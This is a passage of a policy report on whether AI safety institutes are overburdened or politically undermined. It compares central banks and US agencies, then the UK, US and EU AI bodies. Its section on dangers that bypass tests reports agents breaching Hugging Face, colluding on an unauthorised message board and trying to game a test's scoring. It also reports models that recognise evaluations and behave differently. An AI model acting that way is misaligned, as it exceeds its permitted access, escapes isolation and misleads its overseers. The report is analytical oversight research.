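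The Bank's wider mandate does little to explain the fall in public satisfaction. Its tasks grew most in April 2013, when it took over supervising individual banks and one of its committees gained legal powers to protect the financial system as a whole. Eight years later, satisfied people still clearly outnumbered dissatisfied ones. The balance between the two groups then dropped by 46 points in two and a half years, while the Bank's tasks barely changed and inflation reached 11.1 per cent.

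The lowest reading came ten months after inflation had peaked. By then Bank Rate was 5.25 per cent, and 40 per cent of respondents thought lower interest rates would be best for the economy, the highest share since 2008. Some of them were probably unhappy about high interest rates as well as inflation. Opinion was similar in May 2026, when 78 per cent of respondents thought faster price rises would weaken the economy and 4 per cent thought they would strengthen it, but 38 per cent wanted interest rates to go down and only 12 per cent wanted them to go up. The median respondent also put current inflation at 5 per cent, above the 3.3 per cent that Bailey had explained to the Chancellor in April. People who overestimate inflation may judge the Bank more harshly than its record deserves.

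Comparisons with the years before 2008 are less exact, because the survey moved from face-to-face interviews to an online questionnaire in May 2020. In the earlier interviews, satisfaction was much higher before the financial crisis and fell during it, but never as low as in 2023.

Trust in the ECB followed a similar course. Before 2008, European Commission polls showed that clearly more people in the euro area trusted the bank than did not. By the early 2010s the reverse was true. In 2013 the economists Michael Ehrmann, Michel Soudan and Livio Stracca attributed the fall to the weak economy, a general loss of trust in European institutions and the troubles of commercial banks. The ECB did not supervise those banks at the time, so the last finding supports Issing's view that people hold a central bank responsible for financial crises whatever its legal duties. The ECB took on supervision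 in late 2014, when trust was near its lowest point. Trust recovered over the next few years but weakened again when inflation rose in 2022.

These figures fit Issing's idea of exaggerated expectations better than his idea of too many tasks. They do not prove it, because a bad outcome can damage an institution even when people's expectations of it are reasonable. A better test would be to ask people how much control they think the central bank has over prices, and check whether those who overestimate its control are more dissatisfied when inflation rises.

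The Bank of England also kept its independence despite low satisfaction. Liz Truss promised to review its mandate while campaigning to become prime minister in 2022, but she left office after seven weeks without doing so.

### Unclear goals and poor performance

An institution can be popular and work badly, or the reverse. To study performance, researchers have turned to American federal agencies, which are numerous enough to compare. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, measured four ways in which an agency's goals can be unclear:

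- *Mission comprehension ambiguity* means that the agency's mission is hard to understand.
- *Directive goal ambiguity* leaves room for interpretation about what staff should do to reach a goal.
- *Evaluative goal ambiguity* makes it hard to judge whether the agency has reached it.
- *Priority goal ambiguity* leaves staff unsure which goals come first.

Chun and Rainey compared these measures with federal employees' answers to a 2000 government survey. They used the answers to score each agency on managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality, and controlled for many other differences between agencies. Agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity scored lower on all four. Priority ambiguity, which is closest to the problem of having too many tasks, was associated with less effective management but not with lower scores on all four measures.

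The study therefore gives stronger support to Tucker's demand for goals that outsiders can monitor than to a short list of goals. There is no agreed measure of AI safety, and shortening an AI institute's list of tasks would not create one. The evidence is limited, however, because employees were rating their own workplaces and bad management may have led to vague goals rather than the reverse.

### Regulators with a second job

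In his Harvard dissertation *Structured to Fail?* (2012), Carrigan studied regulators that also do other work, such as collecting revenue or providing services. He used ratings from the White House budget office, which scored 1,062 government programmes between 2002 and 2008. Each rating included a score from 0 to 100 for how far the programme had achieved its goals. Carrigan averaged these scores for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with more money. He also used staff surveys from 2006 and 2008 to measure how clearly employees understood their agency's goals.

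| Type of agency | Number | Average score for achieving goals | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Only regulatory programmes | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Agencies with both kinds of programme scored about 9 points lower than the rest. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for funding and political leanings, and the same size when he compared agencies within the same department. The ratings were partly political. The budget office worked for President George W. Bush, and agencies that experts considered more conservative received better scores. The difference in politics between the Labor Department and the more conservative Interior Department corresponded to about 11 points, slightly more than the gap for mixing tasks.

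Several of Carrigan's results are hard to explain by overload alone. Within the mixed agencies, regulatory programmes scored an average of 49.0 and the others 48.2, although critics often say these agencies neglect regulation in favour of their other work. Mixing programmes of other kinds, such as grants and research, usually made no clear difference, but for services that federal employees provided directly, mixing was associated with a score about 11 points lower. Unclear goals explained only part of the mixed regulators' poor results.

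Another explanation Carrigan offered is that the tasks often depend on each other. Suppose an agency both leases land to oil companies and inspects their wells. It can keep the two groups of staff apart to prevent conflicts of interest, but they may then fail to share information. Splitting the agency in two could make this worse. Governments may also combine tasks because they are hard to separate, in which case the agency might have scored badly under any structure. Breaking up a mixed agency would therefore not necessarily raise its score, despite the 9-point gap.

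His main case was the Minerals Management Service, which the Interior Department created in 1982. It collected the government's income from oil and gas, leased areas of seabed and regulated safety on offshore rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig started a spill of roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Politicians and commentators blamed the agency's conflicting missions, and within a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would split it into three.

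Carrigan disputed this diagnosis. The Minerals Management Service had kept the staff who collected revenue in a separate division from those who managed offshore drilling, to limit the conflict between their goals. For most of the agency's history, its worst problems were in revenue collection, and he traced them to poor coordination between the divisions. The department had put leasing and safety regulation together because two earlier agencies had failed to coordinate them. Carrigan thought the agency favoured drilling largely because politicians and the public wanted more oil and gas. He did not rule out that conflicting goals contributed to the disaster.

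Official investigations offer his critics some evidence. Between 2000 and 2007, staff in a Louisiana office that oversaw offshore operations accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from the industry. But one employee told investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. Moving revenue collection to another agency would not have weakened those ties.

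Carrigan refined his argument in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018). He found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies, leaving staff unsure which task took priority. However, in his 2017 book, which grew out of his dissertation, he had concluded that combining such missions can sometimes be better than separating them.

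The British AI institute has a mild version of this conflict because it looks for faults in the models of companies whose goodwill it needs. By Carrigan's reasoning, this conflict is more concerning than the number of tasks the institute has.

### Whether delegation moves the blame

Politicians may have their own reasons to give an institution an impossible job. In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood argued that officials organise government partly to avoid blame. In what he called the "agency strategy", politicians hand a risky task to another body so that it takes the blame if something goes wrong. The incentive is strong because voters tend to punish failures more than they reward successes. According to a review on an LSE blog, Hood did not explain everything this way, since politicians also like to take credit.

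If Hood is right, politicians create some overburdening on purpose to shift blame, and will resist attempts to end it. But this works only if the public blames the institution instead. Hood also described "blame reversion", in which the blame returns to the politician who delegated the task.

*Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) tested the strategy with an online experiment. The researchers asked 1,000 people to imagine living in an English town where elected politicians used taxes to maintain the streets, and showed them photographs of badly damaged roads. They then randomly divided the participants into four groups of 250, and each group read different information about who managed the work from day to day. All participants rated how much the politicians were to blame, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

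| Who managed the work, according to the information | Average blame for politicians |
|---|---|
| No information | 75.4 |
| Politicians | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government | 76.4 |
| A private company | 77.9 |

Participants who read about the government unit blamed politicians 4.2 points less than those who read that politicians managed the work themselves (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8). This average effect was small, about a fifth of the standard deviation of individual answers. The drop among those who read about a private company was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither group blamed politicians less than people who had read nothing about who managed the service.

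In the experiment, delegating therefore helped politicians only in comparison with visibly taking charge. Politicians who took charge received 5.2 points more blame than when participants had no information. A minister who regularly cites an AI institute's work may run a similar risk, although people could react differently to an AI disaster than to potholes.

Other experiments have produced mixed results. *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (2025) repeated the study with 3,600 people, including samples in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, hiring a private company did reduce the blame on politicians, though the effects were usually weaker in those two samples. Marvel and Girth (2015), in *Citizen Attributions of Blame in Third-Party Governance*, expected people to blame politicians less when the politicians seemed to have less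 control over a service, but found only mixed support for this.

James and colleagues measured how much people blamed politicians, but not how much they blamed the unit or the company. The harm to an institution's reputation depends on how much people blame the institution itself. Jaclyn Piatak, a public administration researcher, came closer to measuring this with an experiment that compared local governments and private contractors. Participants mostly blamed whoever provided the service directly. An AI institute tests models that developers provide, so the result could mean that people would blame the developer first.

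In a real scandal, blame can reach both the agency and the minister. In September 2002, the education secretary, Estelle Morris, dismissed the chairman of England's exam regulator after a dispute over the grading of A-levels, the country's school-leaving exams. She resigned less than a month later, having faced several problems, including the exam dispute.

### The president's power to remove agency heads

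Recent events in the United States test whether institutions lose independence because they are overburdened or because a politician wants control. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the five-member Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but Trump gave no cause. The ABA Journal described the dismissals as part of a campaign to replace seemingly liberal leaders of independent agencies with loyalists.

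Slaughter sued and won in two lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president no longer has to give a reason for dismissing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) explained. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that such officials are accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove them (quoted in Texas Standard).

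Overload cannot explain whom Trump chose to dismiss from the FTC, because its Republican members worked under the same mandate and kept their jobs. A narrow mandate would not have protected the dismissed commissioners. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported the dissenting justices' warning that the president could now remove the heads of many other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board. The Chemical Safety Board has one of the narrowest mandates in the American government. It investigates chemical accidents and recommends improvements, but cannot fine anyone or make rules.

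At the same time, the Federal Reserve came under pressure from Trump, who throughout 2025 demanded lower interest rates and threatened to dismiss Powell, the Fed's chair. That August he wrote to Lisa Cook, another Fed board member, saying that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements and declaring her removed. According to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, Cook sued and kept her post while the case went through the courts. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the Fed over his testimony to Congress about renovating its buildings. He called this a pretext for pressuring the Fed over interest rates.

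The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day as Slaughter's case, voting five to four to let Cook stay until the lower courts decide. In an earlier order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, it had called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity." The new exception for the Fed may be fragile. In *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, Bomboy (2026) read the decision narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the ruling was in "serious tension" with the one in Slaughter's case, according to Talking Points Memo.

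The exception does give supporters of narrow mandates a new argument. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) explained that the exception rests on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy, and that it is not yet known how much executive power the Fed can exercise while its leaders have this protection. The Fed also regulates banks, which looks much more like the FTC's work. If a later court protects the Fed only when it sets monetary policy, the Fed will have lost some independence because of its additional tasks, even if it performed them well.

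The administration also accused the Fed of doing too much. In September 2025 Bessent, the Treasury secretary, argued that the Fed's expanding activities had put its independence at risk, much as Warsh had argued that spring. But Trump's own complaint was mainly about interest rates, the core of any central bank's mandate. The timing also does not fit the explanation that the Fed came under pressure because it had failed. American inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in June 2022, when President Biden was promising to respect the Fed's independence. In 2025 inflation was close to 3 per cent and the Fed's tasks had hardly changed, but Trump was now president.

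### The American AI centre

The Commerce Department's AI centre had far less power than the Fed, but the administration removed its director and stopped it from publishing its assessments. These actions left the centre with the same tasks and less freedom to perform them. Officials who thought the centre had too much to do would more likely have cut its tasks or given it more money.

Political will therefore better explains what happened to the centre. The centre was small and had no basis in law, which may have made it an easier target, and it had no public reputation like the FDA's to protect it.

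This is only one case, and the evidence is incomplete. The centre's responsibilities were broad for its budget, so it may have been overburdened as well. Since it stopped publishing, outsiders have had little way to tell whether its work was good enough.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

Overload and political will can both end with an institution under tighter control, but they should leave different traces along the way.

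| Evidence | If overload is the cause | If political will is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | New tasks or a visible failure | A change of government or a dispute over a decision |
| Which institutions suffer | Those with the widest mandates or the worst recent results | Those whose leaders or findings the government dislikes |
| What politicians change | Tasks, budgets and legal duties | People, access and permission to publish |
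| What restores independence | A shorter mandate or more resources | A new government, even if the mandate stays the same |

The FTC dismissals fit the last column on the first three points. The Bank of England does not fit the overload column well, because it missed its inflation target by nine percentage points in 2022 and kept its independence.

The two causes can also work together. A politician who already wants to control an institution can use its failures as a justification, and people disappointed by those failures may be less willing to defend it. To measure this, researchers would need to compare similar attacks on popular and unpopular institutions and see which ones legislators, courts and the public protected. The American cases are a poor test because the courts decided them on constitutional history, regardless of what the public thought of the FTC or the Fed.

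The British AI institute may provide better evidence. It has gained tasks under two governments, and ministers still praise it. If ministers restrict what it publishes after it misses a deadline for the new international standards, overload would be a plausible cause. Political motives would be the more likely explanation if the restrictions instead follow its report of a serious fault in a model from a company the government wants to attract.

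## How to test whether a mandate can be met

Before blaming an institution's troubles on overload or politics, it helps to know whether it could ever have met its mandate. Economists have two formal tests for this. Tinbergen's rule compares the number of goals with the number of tools. Holmström's informativeness principle identifies which results outsiders can fairly use to judge an institution.

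### Counting targets and instruments

In 1952 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen explained that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments to hit them all, because someone who can adjust only one number can usually satisfy only one equation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a central bank can change only its interest rate, *r*, and that the economy responds as follows:

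inflation = 5 − *r*

unemployment = 3 + 0.5*r*

The bank wants inflation of 2 per cent and unemployment of 4 per cent. An interest rate of 3 per cent gives the right inflation, but unemployment is 4.5 per cent. A rate of 2 per cent gives the right unemployment, but inflation is 3 per cent. No single rate achieves both. Now suppose the government can also change its spending, *g*, and each unit adds 0.5 points to inflation and takes 0.5 points off unemployment:

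inflation = 5 − *r* + 0.5*g*

unemployment = 3 + 0.5*r* − 0.5*g*

With an interest rate of 4 per cent and two units of extra spending, the country hits both targets.

The new instrument has to work differently from the old one. Suppose the bank bought bonds instead, and each unit of purchases added 0.5 points to inflation and took 0.25 points off unemployment. A half-point cut in the interest rate would do the same. Buying bonds would therefore give the bank no new choices, and whenever inflation was 2 per cent, unemployment would still be 4.5 per cent.

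The rule has limits. A bank with one instrument and two targets can still compromise between them, and if the targets usually move together, one instrument may be enough for both. Having enough instruments doesn't guarantee success either, because an instrument can become less effective, as interest rates did after 2008. The American economist William Brainard argued in 1967 that when policymakers are unsure how well their instruments work, they can benefit from using several even for a single target.

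The British AI institute fails Tinbergen's test if its targets include everything ministers have promised. They have linked its work to warning the government, protecting citizens and giving businesses the confidence to adopt AI. The institute can test models, publish reports and brief ministers, but these all work the same way, by informing someone who then decides what to do. The targets can also conflict. A report that testers broke the safeguards on every model usefully warns the government, but it may discourage businesses from using AI.

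### Judging people by what a result reveals

The economist Bengt Holmström studied how an employer should pay someone whose effort the employer cannot see. In 1979 he showed that pay should depend on a measure only if it adds information about what the person did beyond what the employer's other measures provide, because otherwise the employer is rewarding or punishing luck.

Let *a* be the person's effort, *x* a result the employer already uses and *y* a possible extra measure. The employer should ignore *y* if, once *x* is known, its probability is the same whatever the person did:

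P(*y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*y* | *x*)

This differs from judging people only by what they control. A farmer does not control the rain, but a landowner who knows how much rain fell can better judge from the harvest how hard the farmer worked. Similarly, an AI institute does not control whether a company gives it a model, but anyone judging the institute after an accident should find out whether it had the model.

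Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observed that regulation usually assumes a company knows the risks of its activities and can control them. They were writing about companies that use AI agents, which can act in ways their users did not foresee. An AI institute that reports a fault knows about the risk but cannot control it, so it can fairly be held responsible for the quality of its report but not for what happens next.

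Holmström had pay in mind, but a public institution mostly risks its reputation, budget and independence. His principle also applies to judging one agent at a time, so an accident may be weak evidence about the institute's testers but good evidence about the ministers who decided their powers.

### From a government test to a safer outcome

A government test makes people safer only if the institute gets access to the model and detects the danger, and the developer then acts on the finding.

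Access is voluntary by design. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) listed the lack of regulatory powers as a basic feature of the British, American and Japanese institutes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) later counted 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or an equivalent, none of which had named its institute to monitor breaches of AI prohibitions. The paper concluded that "evaluation capacity was built without the authority to act on it".

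In autumn 2026, Anthropic withheld a model from the British institute, and the dispute showed how fragile voluntary access can be. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, had already noted that no rule required anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refused access. Without such a rule, outsiders cannot reliably tell whether the institute saw every important model in a given year or only half of them.

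An institute also needs people and money to use the access it gets. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) put the average institute's budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen. The British institute is unusual in having more than 100 technical specialists. The paper also criticised the institutes for covering only the dangers of the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. An institute with that remit would not examine an ordinary automated system that wrongly refused people welfare payments, even though many people would call that an AI safety problem.

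Detection has become harder as models have improved. The British institute's tests can reveal dangerous abilities. Rost noted that its 2025 trends report found that advanced models succeeded in more than 60 per cent of attempts at benchmark tasks related to copying themselves, although they were unlikely to manage this in real conditions. But it is harder to show that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt or more computing time may bring out something the testers missed.

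Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Rost cited research in which models did so with about 80 per cent accuracy, and wrote that they adjust their behaviour accordingly. This is a reason to trust a reassuring result less, but testers cannot calculate how much less from the accuracy figure, because it measures only recognition. A model could recognise every test and behave the same way in all of them, or recognise a few and hide something important in those.

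Testers can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. When a model passes almost every task, testers can tell that it is very capable, but not how capable it is or how much its successor has improved. This is a serious problem for an institute whose mission is to prevent surprise.

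The developer then has to act on the institute's findings. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) noted that the first institutes could not punish a company or make it pause deployment. Companies have often fixed faults voluntarily, but no public record shows what share of the faults found by the institutes they have fixed, or how quickly.

Governments are generally weaker at reducing and controlling AI risks than at testing for them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public documents to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of advanced AI. Almost 40 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. Only about one-fifth had similar arrangements for reducing risks, restricting what systems may do and controlling their deployment.

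### Dangers that bypass the test

In July 2026, a test meant to reveal danger caused a serious incident. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and between 11 and 13 July, agents from this test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident.

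METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The harm came before any release, so a government test timed for a release would have come too late. Even a perfect tester could have warned OpenAI only if it had examined the agents or their isolation earlier. Unlike testing a finished model, this would require an institute to know what a company was running internally and with what safeguards, and to be able to object before the company's test began.

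The same gap exists during training, when a model can gain dangerous abilities, or have the chance to act on them, weeks or months before the company has anything to submit to a tester. An institute that sees only the finished model cannot reduce that part of the risk itself, although its research may help companies do so.

Foreign models present another problem. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cited independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. Some Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so British testers can download and examine them without permission, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Because of the lag, testers who find a dangerous ability in a leading American model can give the government some warning of what an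 open model may soon be able to do.

A model can also become dangerous after the test. Reed and colleagues described how a developer trains a model, other companies adapt it, and a customer then connects the adapted model to its own systems. Each party knows something the others do not, and a fault may arise only when their work is combined. The tester may have examined the original model correctly without seeing the product that caused the harm.

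### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the links combine. Every number in it is invented. Suppose an institute's tests cover 60 per cent of the risk of a serious AI incident, while the rest comes from internal use, training, foreign models and other dangers it never sees. The tests detect 70 per cent of the risk they cover, and developers act on 80 per cent of the findings, preventing the harm each time. The share of the total risk that the institute averts is

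0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336

or about 34 per cent. If the chance of a serious incident is 20 per cent a year without the institute, it is about 13 per cent with it. This would be a great success for a small public body, but a serious incident would still be likely within a few years.

The calculation also shows what each reform could achieve. If a new law made developers act on every finding, the share of risk averted would rise to 42 per cent. Perfect detection would raise it to 48 per cent, and complete coverage to 56 per cent. In this example, a power to order fixes helps least, because developers already act on most findings. If they acted on only 20 per cent, the institute would avert about 8 per cent of the risk, and the same power would increase that fivefold. Choosing between more staff, better access and stronger powers therefore requires an estimate of which rate is lowest: coverage,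 detection or action on findings.

The 80 per cent figure could also be misleading. Developers may fix the easy faults and leave those that would delay a release. If the findings they acted on accounted for only half of the detected risk, the institute would avert 21 per cent of the total risk rather than 34 per cent.

Now consider what an outsider can learn from an incident. Suppose that at the start there is an equal chance that the institute is fully effective, as described above, or completely ineffective, finding nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is effective after a year with an incident is

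0.133 / (0.133 + 0.2) ≈ 0.40

After a year without one, it is

0.867 / (0.867 + 0.8) ≈ 0.52

An incident lowers the probability from 50 to about 40 per cent, and a quiet year raises it only to about 52 per cent. Raising it above 90 per cent would take 28 quiet years in a row. Holmström's principle therefore implies that the yearly record of disasters should count for little in judging the institute.

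Investigators can learn much more if they find out how the incident happened.

| What outsiders know | Yearly chance if the institute is effective | Yearly chance if it is ineffective | Probability that it is effective, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident occurred | 86.7% | 80% | 52% |
| An incident occurred, cause unknown | 13.3% | 20% | 40% |
| The danger never passed through its tests | 8% | 8% | 50% |
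| It tested for the danger and missed it | 3.6% | 12% | 23% |
| It reported the danger and the developer did not act | 1.7% | 0% | 100% |

The same disaster could therefore count heavily against the institute or clear it completely. The last row reaches 100 per cent only because the example assumes that an ineffective institute never finds anything, but even under looser assumptions, an ignored warning would be evidence that the testers did their job. People more often assume that any disaster is the safety institute's failure, and on that assumption they would blame the testers.

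Few countries collect the information needed for this test. The World Internet Conference found that only 6 of its 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without such arrangements, outsiders usually know only that an incident occurred, so they unfairly judge the institution the same way whether it could not have seen the danger, missed it, or gave a warning that was ignored.

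### How two 2026 papers would score AI bodies

Published assessments of AI bodies focus less on what each body could have done. Rost rated six arrangements for overseeing AI, three of which are relevant here, as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

| What Rost assessed | UK institute | EU AI Act | Companies' voluntary pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: public reasons that those affected could accept | Strained | Strained | Failing |
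| Accountability: a duty to explain conduct to a forum that can impose consequences | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Corrigibility: outside power to correct or stop an AI system | Failing | Adequate | Strained |
| Non-domination: a real chance for affected people to challenge decisions | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity: authority at a level where it can work | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
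| Resilience: the ability to keep working under stress | Strained | Adequate | Failing |

Rost criticised the British institute's mandate and independence because ministers had created it without legislation and changed its scope within 15 months. If it lost political support, nothing would replace it. That is a reasonable warning about its independence. The framework has no separate score for resources, although Rost lowered the FDA's resilience score partly because the agency had lost about 15 per cent of its staff.

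The scores for corrigibility are hard to defend. Rost defined "failing" as having no external mechanism to correct or halt a system, and gave that score to the British institute. The voluntary pledges have no such mechanism either, but Rost gave them the better score of "strained" because companies can correct their own models. The companies that work with the British institute can also correct theirs. Rost acknowledged that another analyst could reasonably rate the pledges as failing.

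The accountability scores also measure different things. For the FDA, Rost mainly considered whether the agency could hold manufacturers to account. For the British institute, much of the evidence concerned whether it published its own work and answered to Parliament. An institute can do both and still be unable to make a developer explain anything.

Rost assigned the ratings alone and presented the patterns in them as hypotheses. The ratings also predate August 2026, when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The most useful result is the "failing" rating for corrigibility, provided readers take it as a judgement on the powers ministers gave the institute and not on its staff.

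Prabhakar and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for scoring institutions but did not score any. Their framework has 25 criteria for a country's AI policies, and evaluators give each part of a criterion a score from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified). One criterion covers institutions and includes separate scores for the oversight body's mandate, its independence and authority, and its resources and expertise.

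Three features make these scores a poor test of whether a body is overburdened. First, a body gets the top score for its mandate if it has primary responsibility for "all major policy areas". A government could therefore improve its score by adding tasks, even if the body could not perform them.

Second, independence and legal authority share a single score. A regulator with strong powers under a minister's control could get the same score as an independent adviser with no powers, even though the two need different reforms. The British institute's main problem is a lack of authority, while the American centre has recently had too little of both.

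Third, the overall result is an average. A body that scored 5 for its mandate and 1 for its resources would average 3 on those two items, the same as a body that scored 3 on both, even though the first has a huge job and no money while the second has a modest job and some money. A test for overburdening should measure the gap between the two scores. The framework already compares resources with mandate to some extent, because a body scores 3 for resources if it has some funding but not enough to match its mandate.

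Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledged that their method measures the written content of policies, not whether they work. They scored only legal force, as an illustration, giving 5 to the EU's and South Korea's AI laws and 2 to Singapore's voluntary framework. They noted that detailed guidance sometimes describes good practice more clearly than a law does.

The World Internet Conference came closer to measuring the means behind a mandate, although it assessed countries rather than individual bodies. Two-thirds of its countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting AI standards, but only 7 of 24 had stable arrangements for organisation, funding, political will and the capacity to carry out policy, which were combined in one indicator. This fits the idea that governments assign tasks more readily than they pay for them, but a low score could reflect too little money or too little political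 interest. The assessment also relied on public documents, so a government that publishes a lot can look better prepared than one that does the same work but publishes less. Much of the writing team came from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and China was one of the countries assessed.

### Three bodies compared

The table below assesses three bodies, as they stood in early December 2026, using Tinbergen's rule, Holmström's principle and the chain from test to outcome. The judgements are this report's own and do not come from the works cited.

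| Test | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough independent instruments for its goals? | No. It can inform others but cannot make them act. | No. It can inform officials, who may ignore it. | Mostly. The EU can demand information, require fixes, restrict models and impose fines. |
| Access to models | Partial. It depends on companies and, for several weeks in 2026, depended on the White House. | Partial. Agreements are voluntary, but the leading developers are American. | Strong in law for models on the EU market. |
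| Ability to detect dangers | The best of the three, though no tester can rule out a hidden ability. | Unclear, because it has stopped publishing its assessments. | Doubtful. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in August. |
| Action on its findings | Weak. Developers decide. | Weak. Senior officials have sometimes acted, but need not consult it. | Strong in law, but largely untested. |
| Dangers outside its reach | Many, including internal use and most training | Many, unless companies agree to show it their internal work | Fewer, but still including models used only abroad |
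| Can outsiders judge its own work? | Partly, from its reports and companies' documents | Hardly | Partly, and more easily once it has made decisions |
| Can it meet its mandate? | Yes for reducing surprise; no for protecting citizens or raising growth | Yes for assessing models that companies provide; no for coordinating federal action | Possibly, if it can hire enough specialists |

The British institute's result depends on whether one tests its 2023 mission or ministers' later promises. By this assessment, ministers could remove much of the mismatch by promising less on the institute's behalf, without changing its work.

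The verdict on the AI Office is the least certain. Its instruments match its goals best, but its powers are new and its evaluation team is small. Its problem is closer to Issing's operational overburdening, while the British institute's is more expectational.

The American centre is the hardest to assess because it may be doing excellent technical work in private. But a mandate to coordinate other agencies requires some authority over them, or steady support from someone who has it, and in 2026 the centre had neither. A larger budget would improve its tests but would not provide that authority or support.

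### What each body could fairly answer for

If the public can learn little about an AI institute from each year's disasters, it needs other ways to judge the institute. A good measure shows what the staff did and is hard for them to improve by choosing easy work.

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant faults. An outside group could plant a dangerous fault in each of ten models, mix these with ordinary models and ask the institute to find the faulty ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an effective team has a 70 per cent chance of finding each fault and an ineffective one has a 20 per cent chance. If the team found seven of the ten, the probability that it was effective would rise from 50 to more than 99 per cent. One exercise would provide better evidence than 28 quiet years. However, the outside group can plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of, and the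 institute might prepare for the exercise at the expense of its real work. The group would have to change the faults each time.

The British institute could also publish forecasts, so that outsiders can judge how well it prevents surprise. It might say there is a 70 per cent chance that some model will complete a particular hacking task by the following June. Outsiders could then calculate the forecast's Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 70 per cent forecast would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it did not, while someone who always answered 50 per cent would always score 0.25. Some forecasts would have to stay secret for security reasons, but a parliamentary committee could check those in private.

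Three further figures would help the public to judge the British institute:

- the number of major models released in Britain that it tested beforehand, with the names of developers that refused and the number of days each of the others allowed;
- the time between finding a serious fault and telling the developer and ministers;
- the share of serious faults that remained when it retested the model.

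The institute would be accountable for requesting access and for how quickly it reports, while developers would be accountable for refusing access and for leaving faults unfixed. Publishing figures on all four together would make it harder for either side to take credit for the other's work or blame the other for its own failures.

A fair measure for the American centre would be how often its assessments reached officials before they decided on an export control or a release. The centre would be responsible for finishing on time, and the officials for reading the assessment and recording their reasons if they disagreed. While the results remain secret, a congressional committee or the Commerce Department's inspector general, its independent auditor, could check a random sample. The centre could also report how many of its agreements with companies had led to a completed test.

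The EU AI Office can be held accountable for more because the Commission has legal powers. It could publish how many of the riskiest models it examined each year, how long it took to reach a decision after receiving a company's documents, and whether companies made the changes it required. Courts will eventually provide another measure by upholding or overturning the Commission's decisions. None of these measures should have a target. An office with a target for fines could pursue small companies over missing paperwork, and one trying never to lose in court could avoid cases against the largest developers.

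Each body would also need an outsider to choose some of the work the public judges it by. An auditor could pick several tests or cases at random and ask independent experts whether the staff had looked for the right dangers and reported them clearly. This would cost more than counting completed tests, and specialists at a small institute would have to spend some of their time on the review.
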